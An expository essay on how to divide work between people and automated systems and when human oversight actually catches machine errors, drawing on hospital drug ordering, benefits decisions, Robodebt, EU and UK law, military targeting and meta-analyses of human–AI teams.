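*Can anyone undo the action?* If so, the organisation can let the machine act and correct its mistakes afterwards. Otherwise, it has to check before the machine acts. The answer often changes partway through a process. The benefits office can delete a drafted refusal and repay money it wrongly withheld, but it can't reverse an eviction that happened before the repayment. Designers should put the strongest check just before the step that makes a mistake permanent.

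*How long is there to intervene?* A person on the loop can prevent harm only if they have time to notice the problem, understand it and act before the harm is done. The time needed to understand the problem is easy to leave out of the estimate. Fitts and colleagues warned that air traffic controllers couldn't make intelligent decisions in an emergency unless they had been following the traffic for a short time beforehand. If there isn't enough time, the designer can slow the process down, automate the emergency stop, or require approval in advance.

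*Can a person check the result faster than they could produce it?* Let *p* be the time a person needs to do the work alone, *c* the time needed to check the machine's version, and *r* the share of results that the person rejects and redoes. The machine saves time only if *c* + *rp* is less than *p*. For a ten-minute task with a four-minute check and one result in five rejected, the total averages six minutes. If the check takes nine minutes, the average is eleven, and the person would be quicker working alone. Towards AI's *Augmentation vs Automation* reports a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which AI help made work about 24% faster, while full automation made it about 18% slower because of the checking. This matters for safety because busy people skip checks that take as long as the work.

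*Will conditions differ from those tested?* Software can fail badly outside the conditions its designers had in mind, like the home thermostat that Bradshaw and colleagues imagined in Antarctica. People generally realise when a situation is unfamiliar and try to cope. Recognising cases that the machine wasn't built for is therefore a separate function, which has to be assigned to a person or a system.

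*Does the person held responsible have the authority and information to act?* Feigh and Pritchett separate authority, meaning who carries out a function, from responsibility, meaning who answers for the outcome. Organisations can give authority to a machine but can hold only people responsible, so automation tends to leave people answering for functions they don't carry out. A person who can't judge the machine's output has little choice but to trust it, and gets the blame if it is wrong. This is a design fault that the person can't fix by being more diligent.

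The Boeing 737 MAX is an extreme case. Hollnagel and Dekker describe how software meant to reduce the differences from earlier 737s pushed the aircraft into a dive in two fatal accidents. The pilots were responsible for the flight, but nobody had told them that the software existed.

*Does the choice depend on values?* A machine may predict more accurately than a doctor how likely a treatment is to work or to cause harm, but better predictions don't settle how much harm is worth risking for a given chance of a cure. Software that ranks treatments already has an answer built in, perhaps one that nobody chose deliberately. If that answer is wrong, testers can't find the mistake by comparing the output with the facts, and the software repeats it for every patient. Law or principle reserves some of these choices for people, however well a machine performs.

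### A drug order, function by function

Suppose a hospital is buying software for ordering drugs. A woman who weighs 60 kg has a serious infection, and one option is gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys and cause permanent hearing loss. With the six questions in mind, the hospital might divide the work like this:

| Function | The machine | People | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
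| Gather the facts | Collects test results, allergies and current medicines | A nurse weighs her; a pharmacist asks what she really takes | Records can be wrong, and asking is cheap |
| Diagnose | Suggests possible causes | The doctor examines her and decides | She may not resemble the cases tested |
| Choose the drug | Lists suitable drugs and their risks | The doctor and patient choose | The choice turns partly on values |
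| Calculate the dose | Does the arithmetic | The doctor confirms the weight and kidney results | Checking the inputs is quick |
| Screen the order | Checks every order for allergies, interactions and excessive doses | A pharmacist rules on the flagged orders | The pharmacist can judge the exceptions |
| Approve the order | Shows the dose beside the facts behind it | The doctor approves, changes or rejects it | The doctor answers for it |
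| Send and schedule it | Does all of it | Staff can cancel or amend it | It is reversible until she gets the drug |
| Prepare the drug | Selects and labels it | A pharmacist verifies it | A wrong vial is easy to spot at this point |
| Give the drug | Matches the label to her wristband | The nurse gives it or withholds it | Nobody can take the dose back |
| Watch for harm | Reports kidney results and drug levels | Staff ask about her hearing and balance | Early signs leave time to act |
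| Continue or stop | Prompts a review before the next dose | The doctor decides | Stopping treatment can also do harm |
| Keep the system working | Logs overrides and faults | A named pharmacist updates the dose rules; the ward practises for outages | The software created this work |

The machine does part of every function in the table, but it performs a function alone only where staff can still reverse the result. The last row draws on Dekker and Woods. It covers maintaining the software's dose rules and rehearsing for outages, which nobody had to do before the hospital bought the software.

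The dose calculation shows why a designer needs to specify which person does a check, rather than assign it to "a human". At 5 mg per kilogram, the woman should get 300 mg. If somebody enters her weight in pounds in a field meant for kilograms, the software will multiply correctly but use 132 kg as her weight and propose 660 mg. A pharmacist in the basement might well accept the figure, since some patients do weigh 132 kg, but the nurse at the bedside can see that this one doesn't.

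The choice of drug depends on facts that the machine may estimate more accurately than the doctor, such as how often gentamicin cures this infection and how often it damages hearing. But a patient who tunes pianos for a living may prefer an antibiotic with a slightly lower chance of success. The hospital can also use the nuclear plant's idea and keep some dangerous concentrated drugs off the wards, so that a tired nurse can't pick one up by mistake and the software doesn't have to detect the error.

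### An allocation that looks safe

A supplier might propose a simpler system in which the software gathers the facts, chooses the drug, calculates the dose and fills in the order, and a doctor approves the order. This fits the 1951 list, because the machine does the recall and arithmetic while the human exercises judgement. It also sounds cautious, since no patient gets a drug that a doctor hasn't approved.

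Now suppose one doctor covers several wards at night and finds 40 completed orders waiting. Checking one properly takes three minutes, because the doctor has to open the record, look at the test results and decide whether the drug suits the patient. All 40 would take two hours, but the doctor has fifteen minutes between emergencies, or a little over twenty seconds an order. The approval screen shows only the drug and the dose, so an order for 660 mg of gentamicin looks much like any other.

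The doctor has full authority to reject that order and is responsible for it, but has neither the information nor the time to judge it. Checking the order would take nearly as much work as writing it. The patient had no part in the choice of drug, and the doctor can't tell from the screen that there was a choice to make. If the patient loses her hearing, the hospital's records will show that a doctor approved the dose.

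Telling doctors to be more careful wouldn't give them the missing hour and three-quarters. The hospital could put the weight and kidney results on the approval screen, which would help doctors check the dose but not the choice of drug. It could also stop requiring a signature on every order. If 30 of the 40 orders are routine, such as repeat doses of a mild painkiller, the hospital might, if the law allows, let the software issue them under rules that a senior pharmacist has approved. The hospital itself would then take responsibility for those rules. The other ten orders would still need half an hour of a doctor's time, twice what this doctor has, so the hospital would have to find a second person for the night shift.

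## Decisions that law or principle reserves for people

The hospital could let software issue routine drug orders only if the law allowed it. Some laws reserve decisions for people, and some writers think such laws should go further. Their arguments are easiest to judge when accuracy is set aside, so suppose the benefits office's software makes fewer mistakes than its clerks on every kind of claim, including those that depend on whether two former partners live as a couple. Anyone who still wants a clerk to decide needs a reason other than accuracy.

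### Judgement and calculation

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's typed remarks into questions. It understood nothing, but some users confided in it, and some psychiatrists hoped to develop similar programs to provide automated therapy. This alarmed Weizenbaum, who explained why in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

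Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* separates deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement that people acquire by living among other people. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had asked what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer, and expected the answer "nothing". Weizenbaum thought the question missed the point, because a computer should not be a judge even if it could reach the same verdicts. He objected most to using computers to replace human relationships that rest on respect, understanding or love, and to uses with irreversible effects that nobody can fully foresee.

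Two claims recur in the book. The first is that computers can't understand people because they don't live human lives. Language models have weakened that claim, at least as a prediction of what computers can produce. The second is about what people ought to do. Progress in AI doesn't affect it, but it needs its own support.

Weizenbaum's best support for reserving some decisions for people is a case in which computers obscured who was responsible. While the United States was secretly bombing Cambodia, officers chose to falsify strike reports and used Pentagon computers to turn the real reports into false ones. Admiral Thomas Moorer later regretted that officers had become slaves to the computers, but the computers only gave them something else to blame for their own decision.

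### The right to be heard

Another argument is that officials who are about to change a person's life should respect that person's dignity by treating them as somebody who can answer back. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York could not stop a family's welfare payments without first holding a hearing. The Court said recipients must be able to speak to the person deciding and question hostile witnesses. A written statement was not enough, partly because many recipients could not write well enough to make their case. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also gives people a right to be heard before an authority takes a measure against them.

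Hearings serve two purposes, and the difference matters when a machine could do the listening. One is to catch mistakes, as when a claimant explains that a monthly payment of £400 is a loan from a sister. A language model can read that explanation, ask for evidence and change the result. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court treated hearings largely as a way of controlling errors. It weighed the claimant's interest, the risk of a mistake and the cost to the government, and allowed officials to stop disability payments before holding a hearing.

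The other job is to put the claimant in front of somebody answerable. A clerk may have to defend a cruel refusal in court or be fired for it, and software can't be held to account in these ways, however much it improves. This is a reason to give claimants an answerable person they can reach, but not a reason to have a person decide every claim.

### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013, in the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it by adapting a theory of moral responsibility, and arrived at two conditions.

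The first condition, which they call *tracking*, is that the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Benefits software that refuses every late claim fails this condition if the people responsible for it think a stay in hospital excuses lateness.

The second condition, *tracing*, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The night doctor fails this condition, despite having their name on all forty drug orders, because they don't understand how the software chose the drugs.

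On this account, human approval of every action is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control. This is a better test than counting approvals, but its weak point is tracking, because the people behind a system often have different reasons. A minister may want to recover money quickly, while a clerk may want to pay people what they are legally owed. Software that follows the minister's reasons perfectly will not respond to the clerk's. Somebody has to decide which reasons count before anyone can test whether the software responds to them.

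### The case against a right to a human decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined the possible grounds for such a right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and found none sufficient. Officials, like machines, judge individuals by generalising from earlier cases. Their reasoning is often hidden, even from themselves, and they may come up with their stated reasons only after deciding. Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would require the state to show that its system met a standard of accuracy and fairness.

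Keeping people in charge can also do harm. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases, in which judges decide whether defendants go home or to jail before trial. In a simulation, following the algorithm's predictions could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no more missed court dates. The real gains may differ, and judges may care about things the algorithm ignored, such as whether a defendant has children to look after. Still, if even part of the gain is real, some people are in jail because a judge made the prediction instead of the algorithm.

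The same calculation applies to the benefits office. If clerks get 400 claims in 10,000 wrong and the software would get 250 wrong, reserving the decision for clerks means 150 more wrong decisions, and the dignity of the claimants who receive them matters too.

This reply is strongest where events show who was right, such as when a defendant fails to turn up in court. It is weaker for the decision about the former partners, because people can check that only against other judgements. Calling the software "more accurate" there may only mean that it agrees more often with experienced clerks. A sensible rule would therefore treat the two kinds of decision differently, but most laws in force distinguish decisions by how serious their effects are.

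### European data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as refusing a benefit does. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it with safeguards, or where the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

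If the office wants to keep its decisions outside Article 22, a clerk must review each one before it takes effect, and the review can't be a token one. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* summarises the regulators' position that the reviewer must be allowed to overturn the decision and must know enough to assess all the relevant information. If the office relies on an exception instead, the software may decide first, but a clerk must reopen the case if the claimant asks, listen to the claimant, and be able to change the result.

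The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the first route in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay. A bank refused a loan to a woman with a poor score, and SCHUFA would not tell her how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision and that it had only supplied a number. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

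The judgment means that a bank employee has to weigh other evidence in a way that sometimes changes the outcome, and can't just sign beneath the score. The court didn't specify how often a person must depart from a score. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), takes a similar position, but as practical advice rather than legal interpretation. It advises organisations to presume that a system is deciding by itself where staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

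### The British test

The UK inherited Article 22 and has since replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rested on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The act doesn't list what a person must do for their involvement to be meaningful, but ministers can add detail by regulation.

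The bigger change is that British organisations may now take most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, as long as they tell the people affected, let them make representations and challenge the decision, and provide human intervention on request. The benefits office could therefore let software refuse a claim because the applicant's income is over the limit, and have a clerk hear complaints afterwards. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as medical records, so the office would need explicit consent or a specific legal basis to handle a disability claim this way.

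A clerk who wants their involvement before a decision to count should read the evidence, form a view and be free to act on it. A clerk who hears complaints needs the same freedom, and enough time to deal with everyone who complains.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include software that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for benefits. The company that provides such a system must design it so that an overseer can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, which the act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

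Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July that year, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). *AI Act*, a timeline from the European Parliament's research service, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits decisions, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

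Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Companies that follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the act, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. A provider designing an approval screen today therefore has no official standard for how much information the screen must show.

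Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, but the bias arises in the deployer's office, where the deployer sets the workload and targets. A provider could put a warning on the screen, and the deployer could still give each clerk two hundred files a day. Courts would also struggle to establish that bias had affected a decision, because for many decisions nobody can say what the unbiased answer would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier want future standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI and to hold both provider and deployer to account.

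The act is most concrete about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The act makes an exception where EU or national law considers this disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum. Compliance with this duty is easy to check. Most of Article 14 instead says what overseers must be able to do, and they could have all those abilities without using them.

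### Weapons

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. The American government told other countries in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that human judgement need not mean manual control. The version quoted here dates from January 2023, and the presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to update it.

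The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews, as are certain defences that operators supervise, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles. Whoever authorises or operates a weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. When a weapon picks its own targets, the commander must therefore use judgement in deciding where and when to switch it on, and what it may attack.

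In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen two years later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for both countries to make sure AI always stays under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions.

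Bessent's own versions differ too. In the same interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who orders an air campaign satisfies that version, even if software then picks every target. The other version would require a person to take part in each of those later decisions. "Involved" could mean approving a strike, or just receiving a message about it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The agreement therefore gives an officer no identifiable task.

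### What oversight rules allow

All these rules assume that a person with the right powers and information will catch the machine's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight and found little support for this assumption. Experiments on automation bias suggest that people often can't do what the policies require of them. Green also argues that the policies do harm by making it easier to adopt bad systems. An agency that promises a human check can introduce software it would otherwise have had to defend on its merits, and if something goes wrong, it can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

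The police in Durham, England, started using software called HART in 2017 to predict whether suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but EDPS reports that they often followed the software. That doesn't prove they deferred to it, because they would also have agreed with it often if its predictions were good. But it does mean the public could learn very little about what protected suspects from bad predictions just from knowing that officers made the final decision.

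Green would move the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works before using it. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. This is slower than appointing a reviewer, and elected bodies can approve bad systems too, but the agency has to produce its evidence while it can still decide against the software. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the person who checks individual outputs as one layer of oversight, and assigns other people to watch for patterns and redesign or retrain the system.

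England's exam grading in 2020 shows why an outer layer of oversight needs real power. With exams cancelled because of the pandemic, the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to EDPS, the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The government dropped the algorithm's grades only after students protested.

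### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised false debts against several hundred thousand people who had received welfare payments. It used only a rule and some arithmetic, without any AI.

The payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held figures that employers reported for the year. For years, welfare officers had compared the two and investigated the largest differences, about 20,000 cases a year, often by asking employers for payroll records. The Department of Human Services automated most of this work and rolled the scheme out fully in September 2016. At its height, the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week.

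Each letter asked the recipient to explain a difference between the two sets of figures. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that might be five years old, the software spread their annual earnings evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average. A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The year's earnings are A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. The software would therefore count A$13,000 as unreported income for the thirteen fortnights in which the person earned nothing.

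The scheme also required recipients to show that they didn't owe a debt, whereas officers had previously gathered evidence that one existed. The first letters left out the phone number of the team that could help recipients. In many cases the department added a 10% penalty. It passed some debts to private collectors and took others out of people's tax refunds.

Government lawyers advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow debts based on averaging. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of the department in 2017 that it was charging people money they didn't owe. In the same year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, which would have brought the question before a higher body, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at Carney's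 level. Other recipients therefore had no way of learning about the rulings.

The government conceded a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019. A later class action established that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected roughly A$751 million of it. The government repaid that money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, and its 2023 report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

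A rule that only required an officer to sign each debt would not have prevented the unlawful debts. Officers applied averaging by hand in an early stage of the scheme because their instructions told them to. After complaints in 2017 the department gave staff a larger part in the process, but the averaging continued. The old procedure did protect people, because an officer who rang the employer would have found the missing fortnights.

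Robodebt is also a problem for the idea of tracking, because the software did respond to its sponsors' wish to recover money cheaply. The ministers and senior officials who had the authority to stop it were several levels above anyone who saw an individual file.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can take the blame for a technological system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

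In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators named that as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation.

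Vasquez did neglect the job, but Elish's idea still applies because it concerns how blame is shared out. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, although the investigators had also found fault with an organisation. The night doctor with forty drug orders would be a clearer case, and Gaube and colleagues warn that this kind of oversight creates an illusion of control.

### The strike on a school in Minab

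On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Many of the dead were children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while WYSU's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gives at least 165. The United States opened a formal investigation in March.

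The Pentagon was relying on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data. Senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said that the Pentagon used the system to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Anthropic's model Claude was built into it and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

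The published accounts largely agree that the military was working from old information. Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed but the intelligence record had not been updated. The Decoder cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed the changes years earlier, but that others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems did not share data.

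News reports disagree about AI's role in the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* states its sources' view in its title. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. It also cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who listed over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts as factors. Bloomberg's reporting is cited here through *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article whose title goes further than the findings it relays. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October, and EconoTimes described AI's role as unresolved.

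Even if Maven recommended the school, that would not show that AI caused the strike, because a planner working by hand from the same record might have chosen the same building. Lawfare also considers bad data the likely cause, but argues that AI lets bad data do harm much faster and on a larger scale. It is plausible that staff working at that speed lost the time they would have used to compare old and new photographs, but the public evidence doesn't establish this.

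David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. If so, the strike would meet both versions of what Bessent described, and the missile would count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, so it would not have needed the special review. The person approving the target might still have had no effective way to catch the mistake. Semafor reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance to the school, but that people checking the target against old information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. They would have needed someone to compare recent images with older ones, and military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had asked for that comparison.

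## Comparing a machine alone, a person alone and a person checking a machine

A clerk with the power to overturn the software's mistakes can also overturn decisions it got right, yet most oversight rules are written as if a second look can only help. Whether review reduces errors depends on how often the clerk does each, and on how often the software is wrong to begin with.

### When review reduces errors

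Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. The final error rate is the errors the reviewer leaves in place plus the errors the reviewer adds:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* only if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*.

Say the benefits office's software decides 1,000 claims and gets 4% of them wrong, which is 40 errors. A clerk reviews every claim, corrects 30% of the errors and wrongly changes 2% of the correct decisions. The clerk fixes 12 errors, leaving 28, but introduces about 19 new ones among the 960 correct decisions. The office ends up with 47 wrong decisions, compared with 40 without the clerk. This clerk is 15 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one, but would have to be 24 times as likely to break even.

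A better machine makes the clerk's position worse:

| Machine's error rate | Errors without review | Corrected | Added | Errors after review | *c*/*f* needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 60 | 16 | 156 | 4 |
| 4% | 40 | 12 | 19 | 47 | 24 |
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 20 | 27 | 99 |

The clerk is equally good in all three rows. Review by this clerk reduces errors only while the software gets more than about 6% of claims wrong, since the break-even error rate is *f*/(*c* + *f*). An office that was right to introduce review could therefore upgrade its software two years later and be left with a review step that causes more errors than it removes.

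In other words, review helps when the reviewer turns more wrong decisions into right ones than right decisions into wrong ones. The measure *c* is slightly stricter than the catch rate, because a reviewer can catch the machine's error without correcting the decision, as when a clerk stops a wrongful refusal but then awards the wrong amount.

The formula compares review with the machine alone, but many offices compare review with the people who did the work before. If clerks working alone get 10% of claims wrong, they make 100 errors in 1,000 claims. An evaluation that compared clerks with and without the software would find that errors had fallen from 100 to 47, and the office would probably call the project a success. The office would not know that the software alone would have made 40 errors.

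### When some errors cost more than others

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If *A* is the harm done by a machine error that the reviewer could have corrected, and *B* the harm done by an error the reviewer adds, review does more good than harm when *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e* × *B*/*A*. When the software's error rate is 4%, the clerk corrects 12 errors and adds 19, so review is worthwhile if a machine error does more than 1.6 times as much harm as one of the clerk's. When the rate is 1%, a machine error has to do more than 6.6 times as much harm.

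Drug orders can easily pass that test. A pharmacist who wrongly queries a correct order for gentamicin usually causes a delay, which can be dangerous in a severe infection, but stopping a double dose may save the patient's hearing. Checking can therefore be sensible even when the software is very accurate and most of the pharmacist's queries are mistaken.

A clerk in the benefits office who overturns a wrongful refusal prevents serious harm, but one who overturns a correct decision to pay may cause an eviction. The office can limit the second danger by letting a clerk grant a claim that the software refused, but requiring a colleague's agreement to refuse one that it granted. The comparison should also include the clerk's time. At four minutes a claim, 1,000 reviews take about 67 hours, which the office could otherwise use to telephone claimants or hear appeals.

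### When both fail on the same cases

Managers can easily overestimate *c* by assuming that a clerk who decides 90% of claims correctly will also spot 90% of the software's errors. That would be true if the clerk and the software made their mistakes independently and the clerk studied each claim as if deciding it afresh. The clerk would then miss only four of the software's 40 errors.

A person's errors and a machine's are usually correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together, because the same things make a case difficult for both. If the clerk, working alone, would get half of those 40 claims wrong, the clerk is unlikely to correct many more than 20 of them, however careful the review. The clerk's 90% average is then a poor guide to how many of the machine's errors the clerk will correct.

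Shared information is a common cause of errors that the person and the machine both make. A forged payslip can fool both the software and the clerk who reads the same file, and people who check a military target against the record that produced it will repeat any mistake in it. Software that learned from old decisions may also have learned the office's habitual mistakes. Reviewers also tend to follow the advice they are checking, which creates shared errors that wouldn't exist if they worked alone.

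A reviewer who has different information from the machine may therefore be more useful than a more diligent one who has the same information. The nurse who can see that a patient doesn't weigh 132 kg needs no special skill to find the error in the patient's dose. Similarly, a clerk who telephones the employer can find errors without special skill.

### The evidence from experiments

To find out whether adding a person improves on a machine alone, researchers have to test each of them separately as well as together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that did this. In more than 95% of the combined systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision.

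The experiments yielded 370 comparisons, which Vaccaro and colleagues converted to a common scale, Hedges' *g*. It divides the difference between two average scores by the spread of individual scores, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The benefits clerk's 47 errors fit this pattern, falling between the software's 40 and the 100 that clerks make unaided.

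When people chose among fixed options, a person and an AI together did worse by 0.27 than the better of the two alone. When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19, but that figure rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often includes routine parts, such as boilerplate, which a person can leave to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two decisions.

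Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. When the person was better, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

One of the experiments in the analysis used the same design for several tasks. The AI was 73% accurate at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds, so to match its accuracy, a person checking it had to be at least 2.7 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so for every 100 reviews they made four more of the AI's answers wrong than they corrected. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so for every 100 pictures they corrected 17 more answers than they made wrong. They could hardly have done that if they and the AI had been failing on the same pictures.

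Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. This is plausible, and it would be a problem for oversight, because organisations tend to automate the tasks that machines do better than people.

Results varied enormously between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular office. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combinations, because luck helps determine whether the person or the machine scores higher alone, and the higher score tends to overstate the ability of whichever earned it.

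Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 it covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced that shortfall to 0.20.

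Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The other 91% can't show whether the person added anything to the machine, and the office's evaluation of its clerks has the same gap.

The *AutoAnalysis* project had to deal with correlated errors too. A model from a different company audited samples of the agents' decisions and agreed with 90% of those at the first screening stage. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because models from different families may make similar errors. The researchers also checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check.

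### Doctors compared with a machine

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

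*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same project, describes the simulated cases. A physician or a machine gets two or three sentences about a patient and must then ask questions, order tests and commit to a diagnosis. A language model that has the full case file supplies the answers. It reveals a test result only if somebody orders the test, and it makes up a plausible result if the real patient never had that test. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and decided that none had given away the diagnosis.

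MAI-DxO is a single language model that plays a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, and the others watch costs and check the panel's work. In the earlier paper, a diagnosis counted as correct if it would have led to largely the same treatment as the true diagnosis.

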